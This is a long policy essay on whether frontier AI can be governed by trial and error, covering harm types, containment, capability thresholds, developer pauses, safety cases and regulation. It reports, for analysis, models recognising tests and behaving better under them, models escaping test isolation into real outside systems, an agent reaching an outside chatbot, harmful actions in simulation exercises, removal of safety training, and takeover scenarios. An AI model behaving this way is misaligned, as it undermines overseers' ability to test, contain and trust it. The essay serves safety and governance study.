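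Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009), in *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, reviewed some of the same American histories, including nuclear power and DNA research, to prepare for the genetic engineering of energy crops. They wanted to understand how society responds to new technologies well enough that managing them would be more than "an exercise in trial and error." Many of their lessons concerned public trust and participation. Participation can also improve safety. After Chernobyl, scientists told sheep farmers in Cumbria, England, that they could easily keep their flocks off the contaminated grass, but the farmers knew they couldn't because the pastures had no fences.

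Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, defended cautious trial and error against the view that innovators should be free to proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm. Supporters of that view cite Wildavsky's attack on "trial without error." Dotson replied that Wildavsky wanted errors to be small and few enough for people to learn from them, and also favored reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harm. Dotson also disputed a prediction that people put out of work by driverless vehicles would move into better jobs, since automation in the United States has tended to eliminate jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Morone and Woodhouse had deliberately excluded lost wages, which are a different kind of harm from a meltdown. Including such harms makes the approach relevant to many more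 technologies but makes it harder to agree on what counts as an error.

Woodhouse later came to see the pace of innovation as the central problem. The more new technologies companies introduce at once, the less attention anyone can give to the faults of each. Woodhouse suggested, as one remedy, allowing tax deductions only for innovations certified as high social priorities, which might cut the number of new technologies by half or more. Woodhouse admitted the idea was outlandish by contemporary standards. It would give regulators more time to notice errors, but it would also require somebody to judge the value of an innovation before anyone had tried it. Lindblom's original argument was that people are bad at such judgments.

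## Whether frontier AI allows learning from mistakes

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is improving faster than any technology Morone and Woodhouse studied. It also doesn't fit in one place in their matrix of severity and feedback, because people can use the same model to get medical advice, look for flaws in a bank's software or plan an experiment with a virus. Regulators therefore have to check separately for each harm whether errors are bearable and feedback is prompt, the two conditions for trial and error.

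| Harm | What an error costs | How soon it shows | Whether people can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | Usually little, occasionally a life | Seconds to months | Usually |
| AI-aided cyberattacks | Money, private data, sometimes a hospital's services | Hours to months | Partly |
| Help with biological weapons | Possibly millions of deaths | Perhaps only when people fall ill | No, if the disease spreads |
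| Loss of control of a capable system | Human extinction, in the worst accounts | Perhaps too late to act | Perhaps not |
| Slow loss of human influence | Little at each step, possibly a great deal in total | Years or decades | Less easily with each step |

Faulty answers meet both conditions fairly well. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to provide. Some patients may have suffered, but hospitals could compare the tool's alerts with their own records and switch it off.

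Cyberattacks can do much more damage, though people can repair some of it. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. But a fix protects only people who install it, and nobody can take back data that thieves have copied.

Biological weapons meet neither condition. An attack might not be detected until people fell ill, and years without one would be weak evidence that AI models were safe, just as thirty years without a disaster were weak evidence about American regulators. Researchers can still study each step an attacker would have to complete, as they did with K-12. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information.

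The last two harms are the most disputed, because nobody has seen either one fully develop.

### Gradual release and resilience

Developers already practice a form of trial and error, and most of their known mistakes have been small. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, and reported no strong evidence of misuse during that time. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days later. Reactor builders could not correct a design that quickly. AI is a mixed case by Collingridge's marks of inflexibility, since data centers are large and expensive but the models running in them are easy to replace.

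Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations have to redesign products and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. They also expect organizations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips after being told to fetch them quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it real power.

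They mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They doubt that developers can train a model to refuse all misuse, because the same request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a criminal. They would rely more on email filters, secure browsers and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Like a reactor's containment building, these defenses can work without anyone knowing how the trouble started.

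Narayanan and Kapoor have since refined the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they should have been clearer about the role of resilience against diffuse harms, and that institutions must react nimbly to effects nobody can foresee. Answering the journalist Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they stressed that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability immediately. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Earlier tools that search software for flaws became central to defense, but they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition.

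In September 2026 Narayanan identified full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors in a closed loop, as a point at which people could lose control. Narayanan doubts that it would lead to superintelligence, but considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects do not make AI similar to past technologies. That is true, but the case for trial and error depends more on the effects being gradual than on AI resembling past technologies. A more serious weakness in the case is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that require wide adoption. One group of attackers, or one system that escapes control, could do great damage while most businesses were still deciding how to use AI.

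### Why the first attempt might have to succeed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that trial and error will fail for superhuman AI. They distinguish the period before a system is able to kill everyone from the period after. Developers can learn from failures in the first period, but they would not survive one in the second. The argument has four main premises:

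1. Somebody will build a system that can defeat any human attempt to stop it.
2. Developers cannot specify or check such a system's goals, so it will probably pursue something they did not intend.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems will not reliably work on this one.
4. Its failure would be permanent.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Abilities may develop unevenly, so a system might try to escape before it could succeed, which would give people a warning. Developers could also use other AI systems to watch it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a sufficiently capable system would wait until it expected to win. Early failures would therefore reveal less about patient systems than about clumsy ones.

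The first atomic test, in 1945, is a partial precedent for frontier AI. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) recounts that some physicists feared the test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their understanding of physics suggested that the chance was exceptionally small, though their report still called further work "highly desirable." Nobody has a comparable theory for calculating how a superhuman system would behave.

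Developers may also fail to notice when they are approaching the second period. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

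One success might not be enough, either. If ten developers each build a superhuman system, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of controlling it, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The odds would be better if the first safe system helped prevent later failures.

The premises are too uncertain to establish that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But even a modest chance of permanent failure is enough to rule out ordinary trial and error and to require protection before the trial begins.

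### Tests that a model can recognize

Good test results are reassuring only if a model behaves the same way outside the test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92.

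Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Safe models always pass a certain test, while unsafe ones pass 10 percent of the time if they do not recognize it. If unsafe models never recognize the test, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 91 percent. But if they recognize it 80 percent of the time and always behave well when they do, they will pass 82 percent of the time, and a pass raises that chance only to 55 percent.

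Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. In 2025 Anthropic researchers suppressed signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some cases. This showed that the ordinary test results had been somewhat too favorable. Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests that they had been told were simulations.

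### Models that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A company that keeps the weights private can withdraw a faulty model, but one that has published them can only offer a better version and hope that people switch. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not have reversed any of them.

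People can also remove the safeguards from a published model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had undone the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open-weight models matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier on cybersecurity. So a dangerous ability that a company can restrict today may be beyond anyone's control by next summer.

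Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nobody can control how published weights spread, but they oppose banning them. Open models let more researchers study the risks and make society less dependent on a few companies, whose faults could affect everyone at once. Enforcing a ban would also become more intrusive as training got cheaper, because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium.

These are good reasons not to rely on secrecy for long, but weak reasons to publish immediately. As with the wetland, waiting is valuable when people can learn something before taking an irreversible step. A company that hosts a model for six months can see how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Waiting is worth less if a competitor is about to publish an equally capable model, but this is not the case for the first model with a dangerous new ability.

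### Losing influence through harmless steps

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human work. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at about 60 percent of economic output for over a century, and the money people earn lets them influence what companies produce.

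If AI can do work more cheaply than people, companies that keep people in charge may lose business to those that do not. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture in ways that make further automation easier. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence, even if each AI system did what its designers intended.

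Ordinary feedback could mislead here because output might keep growing while people lost control of it. If labor's share of the economy fell by one percentage point a year, no single year would look alarming, but the share would halve in thirty years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related danger, in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

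*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Strikes, elections or a financial crash might interrupt it, and would also provide some of the missing feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control because more of their work will be supervising AI. Thompson found little sign of mass displacement of workers in 2026. American unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

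This is good evidence against the claim that people have already lost their economic role. It is weaker evidence against the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the early years of that scenario might look much the same. People would probably have more time to correct this harm than to respond to a biological attack, but they are less likely to agree that an error has occurred.

### How fast the models are improving

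METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, defined as the time human experts take to do them. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the length of software task the best model could complete with a 50 percent success rate doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 it was about five hours, and Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the prediction already looked too low. But the estimate for that model was very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

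*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, but says that models still do worse on tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

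Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such measures greatly exaggerate what models can do in practice. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real-world ability would be less than two years behind if it doubled every four months, or about three years behind if it doubled every seven. But Naam also found that the gap was widening, which suggests that practical ability is growing more slowly than measured ability.

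The evidence is also mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's main estimates were that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders cannot fully check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

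Handing more work to AI does not guarantee faster progress. In the September post, Narayanan pointed out that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies, but they ship software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. Narayanan also quoted OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today." Neither point rules out the partial speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic.

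AI could speed up its own development without causing an intelligence explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but does not expect a sudden takeoff.

### Institutions that take years to respond

The formula for a chemical whose harm appears late also applies to a slow institution. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *L* months to issue a rule, that length will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) by the time the rule arrives. For example, the EPA has roughly five years to evaluate and restrict a high-priority chemical, which corresponds to an *L* of about 60 months.

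| Time to respond | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 11 times | 64 times |
| 5 years | 32 times | 380 times | About 33,000 times |

If AI doubled the pace of its own progress, the doubling time would halve and every figure in the table would be squared. The table shows how outdated the evidence behind a rule could be by the time the rule took effect. It does not predict harm, because a model that can complete tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The longest extrapolations are the least reliable, since the trend may not continue for five years.

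In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments cannot wait for unmistakable evidence, because recruiting experts, arranging secure tests and designing flexible legal powers takes years. They also warn against detailed rules for dangers that officials do not yet understand. For example, the personal computer soon made most of Congress's 1992 law on home audio taping obsolete. Winter and Bullock recommend preparing governments to regulate quickly while placing few restrictions on companies for now.

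Preparation of this kind could cut response times from years to months, which would help a great deal with cyberattacks and with a gradual loss of influence. It would not be enough for a contagious weapon or a system that had already escaped control. If open-weight models remain about six months behind closed ones, officials will have about that long to respond after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, before it reaches open-weight models and nobody can withdraw it. A company can act within that time, but a government agency probably can't unless it already has the staff, information and legal authority it needs.

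## Initial safeguards and the burden of proof for frontier AI

A government agency that starts work only after a dangerous ability appears will probably be too late, so developers and governments need some protection in place beforehand. The table below gives a frontier AI counterpart for each of Morone and Woodhouse's five kinds of protection. These counterparts are inferences from their framework, because they did not write about frontier AI.

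| Point of intervention | Counterpart for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Prohibit the activity | Train or release no model above a set level of ability |
| Limit it | Give access to vetted users first, or restrict the tools a model can use |
| Prevent errors from causing an accident | Train the model to behave as intended, and block dangerous requests |
| Contain the accident | Isolate training and tests from other systems, and be able to halt any job |
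| Mitigate the harm | Repair vulnerable software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA |

### Which safeguards work like a containment building

Engineers can design a reactor's containment building without knowing how an accident will start, and they can test it by measuring leaks. Alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend, has neither advantage. Developers have to anticipate how the model might misbehave or how a user might trick it, and nobody can prove that they have covered every case.

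Isolation comes much closer, because it limits what a model can reach, whatever the model is trying to do, and developers can test it by attempting to break out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 explains in its summary, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), that the company does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage. OpenAI puts three barriers between a training job and the internet, and has teams of its strongest models look for a way through.

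Unlike steam, however, a capable model may search for the weakest point in whatever contains it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September another model found a different gap. Staff have to find and close every such gap, so isolation is partly open-ended prevention, and it becomes more so as models improve. In October OpenAI said it would stop giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Cutting off access leaves fewer routes to guard than filtering the connection does.

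Isolation also has to end before anyone can use the model for ordinary work. When OpenAI's staff start using a new model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. From then on, the company relies more on alignment, monitoring, and filters that block dangerous requests. The model loses most of its containment just before the number of people exposed to it starts to rise, unlike a reactor, which keeps its containment building for its whole working life.

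A shutdown mechanism works whatever the cause of the problem, provided that someone notices in time. OpenAI's new control system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of being told to. It acts on the machines that run the model, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function, and the output of frontier models also stops if the control system fails. It cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computers.

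Like the generators at Fukushima, these layers protect much less if one cause can defeat them all at once. A model clever enough to break out of isolation may also be good at evading monitors. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Similar models may miss the same problems.

Outside defenses depend less on foreseeing the cause of harm, but they require thousands of organizations to repair their software before the harm occurs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window," a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. Developers can lengthen it by giving vetted defenders access first, as OpenAI does through its Daybreak program. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind the leading models, defenders have roughly that long before attackers can download a model with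 similar capabilities.

### Setting a threshold early enough

Companies mainly use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger stricter protection, to decide when to add safeguards. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Several developers now publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features these policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, and a procedure for updating the policy.

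OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical." The company will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical," it must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, executives can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All of these people belong to the company that wants to develop or release the model.

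Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced this on September 1, 2026, but had tightened its monitoring of Astra on August 7, when it decided that the model might be that capable. Morone and Woodhouse's second strategy likewise calls for preparing for the worst credible case while the evidence is incomplete.

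The July break-in showed that, under the thresholds, a model can do harm before its developer recognizes it as dangerous enough to need special protection during training. The model mainly responsible was unreleased and about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at the Critical level. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every model at least as capable as Sol whenever the model uses tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewarded attempts.

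A threshold has to sit well below the dangerous level, because models keep improving between tests and while staff build the safeguards. Suppose that ability doubles every *d* months, that developers test every *m* months, and that safeguards take *s* months to prepare. The trigger should then be no higher than this fraction of the dangerous level:

2^(−(m + s)/d)

With a doubling time of four months, tests every three months and six months to prepare safeguards, the trigger should be set at 21 percent of the dangerous level. If the safeguards are ready in advance, the trigger can be set at 59 percent, so preparing early lets a developer go further before it has to stop. The formula assumes smooth progress, and allowing for sudden jumps between tests would require a wider margin.

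### Two pauses and the first safety cases

In the months after the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its August report *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

Under the same document's rules, if the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

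The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, while it looked for the cause and blocked the route at two independent layers. The 35-second halt would shorten the last step of such a response, but somebody has to order it first.

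These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop long enough to repair a known fault, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stop for a year over a danger it did not know how to fix. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but neither was stopping. Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause.

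At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigor of nuclear power or aviation, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

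A safety case also needs a standard to meet and somebody independent to judge it. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. This threshold sets how large a harm must be to count, but a developer must also decide how low its probability has to be. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive told the council that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable. Taken literally, this is as strict as the Delaney Clause, and no developer could prove compliance.

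OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four outside organizations would examine the company's safeguards. Outside assessments can make a safety case more credible, but an assessor who works at a company's invitation has less power than a regulator who can withhold a license.

### Limiting how capable models become

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

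This would restore a condition that reactor regulators gave up in 1967, when they kept licensing large reactors even though they could no longer guarantee that containment would hold. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

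The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability, *p*, to each piece before seeing it. Its loss, *L*, is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* pieces, and its perplexity follows from that:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's perplexity record, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. The employee still preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using that power more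 efficiently.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found drawbacks in using it as a limit. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a finished model capable. Loss is also easy to game, and limiting it would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning instead.

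The last objection is serious, because a rule could then push development toward the stage where OpenAI's own incidents have occurred. But it is mainly an objection to using perplexity alone, not to having a limit. Developers could set one limit on perplexity as an early warning and another on what the finished system can do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers other possible measures, including how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its actions. These measures relate more directly to the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight.

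### Who has to prove what

The main positions on regulating AI differ most in what happens when nobody has enough evidence.

| Position | Who must produce evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Permissionless innovation | Whoever wants a restriction | The developer proceeds |
| Precautionary licensing | The developer | The developer waits |
| Radical optionality | Developers report what they know, and governments learn to judge it | The developer proceeds for now |
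| EU AI Act | The developer of a high-risk general-purpose model | The developer proceeds unless the European Commission intervenes |

Supporters of permissionless innovation, such as the writer Adam Thierer, want governments to enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They can point to nuclear power, where strict regulation may have kept people burning coal. Winter and Bullock reply that nobody wants to let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely, and that a transformative AI system might have comparable military uses. Wildavsky's objection to "trial without error" gives permissionless innovation limited support, because it depends on each error being small.

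Under precautionary licensing, a developer would need approval before training or releasing a powerful model, much as a drug company does before selling a medicine. The strongest argument for it is that even a small chance of extinction outweighs a large ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. Because of the first point, refusing a license can also carry a catastrophic risk, but the two risks are not necessarily equal, and a developer can often reduce the danger of going ahead by waiting for a test.

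Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", which means preparing governments to regulate while imposing few restrictions now. They would require developers to report on risks, protect employees who disclose dangers, and let independent auditors check whether companies follow their own policies. They would also spend almost without limit on government expertise. The US has room to increase its spending, since Bullock (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

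Bullock acknowledges that libertarians may see this as giving the government power and trusting officials not to imagine reasons to use it. The opposite worry is that officials might never agree on when to use it. Winter and Bullock mention one remedy, a conditional rule that takes effect when a specified event occurs. The event must be defined carefully. For example, a vetoed California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model.

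Keeping options open can also justify more restriction than Winter and Bullock want. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous new ability, no one can withdraw it, however well prepared the government is. The framework of intelligent trial and error therefore suggests that the burden of proof should depend on how easily people can undo a step. A company that can withdraw a model should report its tests and proceed. A company should have to prove safety before it publishes the weights of the first model with a dangerous ability, or before it starts a training run whose isolation might fail. This rule is an inference from Morone and Woodhouse's first two strategies, and it leaves officials to decide which abilities count as dangerous.

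### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed set of duties. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk," which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must:

- evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
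- protect the models against theft and intrusion.

An accompanying Code of Practice offers one way to comply. A company that signs it writes a safety framework and then a report on how each model meets that framework. This demands more than American chemical law did, because an AI developer must carry out evaluations, while a chemical company only had to hand over the toxicity results it already had.

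Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

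The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could act on a break-in like the one in July. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies the European and Californian rules to the company's own work, covers models used only inside the company in some cases where they might get around human oversight. Much of the danger from a highly capable model may arise during this internal use.

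American law requires less. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their safety policies. The Biden administration proposed that developers also report test results and security measures to the federal government. Winter and Bullock estimated that this would have meant about five companies sending an email every few months. The government dropped the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

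### Cost, competition and the advantage of large companies

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts that this will make it harder for new companies to enter the market. Because this cost rises in proportion to computing, it does not favor large companies much by itself, whereas fixed costs do. If secure facilities and a safety case cost a hypothetical $50 million, they would take up 1 percent of a $5 billion budget and half of a $100 million one.

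Governments could reduce this advantage by sharing secure test facilities and by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models. They could not safely exempt small companies altogether, because a cheap model may be as dangerous as an expensive one. A limit on capability might help other companies catch up, since it would hold back the leaders first. But it would favor the leaders if they set it just above the level of their own models and then made the required safeguards too expensive for anyone else.

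Competition also weakens voluntary promises. OpenAI described its September pause as coming "at a real competitive cost," and under its framework, it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, but one careless company could still lower the standard for others.

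How much a pause weakens a developer's competitive position depends on how close its rivals are. An 11-day pause uses up about 6 percent of a six-month lead, which is roughly the lead the best closed models have over open-weight ones. The same pause matters far more between two American companies that release new models every few weeks. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on when to stop, and foreign competition is a weak argument against short pauses. It is a stronger argument against a year-long pause, which would last longer than the lead.

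A shared rule would still need a way to deal with countries and companies that refused to join. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. The closest existing equivalent for AI is the Commission's power to keep a model off the European market, which gives developers elsewhere a commercial reason to meet European standards. That power would have less influence over a developer that earns little in Europe, and almost none over one that gives its models away.

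## Testing, incident reporting and rule revision for frontier AI

No initial safeguards will stop every error, so frontier AI also needs Morone and Woodhouse's other strategies. Applying them to frontier AI is an inference from their framework, although developers already practice a version of each.

### What the tests measure

Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly measure the worst a skilled user could do with a model. In a "capture the flag" exercise, testers hide a piece of information on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and find it. In biological tests, researchers may compare how well people plan an experiment with and without the model's help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Incident Report* that it turns off developers' filters for its hacking tests to learn the full extent of a model's abilities.

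Developers choose most of the tests and often hire the outside companies that run them. Government institutes design their own tests but depend on developers for access to models before release. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the announcement later disappeared from the department's website.

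Neither government's institute can block a release. A bad test result matters mainly through the developer's own safety policy. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to comply with the ones they publish. When they release a model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders took part in them. The state can penalize developers for violating their own standards but not for setting those standards too low.

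### Testing the uncertainty that matters

By mid-2026 developers already knew that their best models were good at hacking, so another high score on a hacking test would have changed few of their decisions. They knew much less about how those models would behave if containment failed, and finding out could have changed how they ran their tests and whom they trusted with an unfiltered model.

In its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed the potential for misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. By contrast, the company's first review of its past tests had found that models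 entered real outside systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

Testers would need about 70,000 runs at the lower rate for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once, but only two runs at the higher rate for a 96 percent chance. The right exercise is therefore far more useful than a large number of ordinary ones, though it was much easier to design after the incidents than before.

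Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs. In each of those runs, they first correctly stated that the exercise was a simulation, so the rate might differ in a real system.

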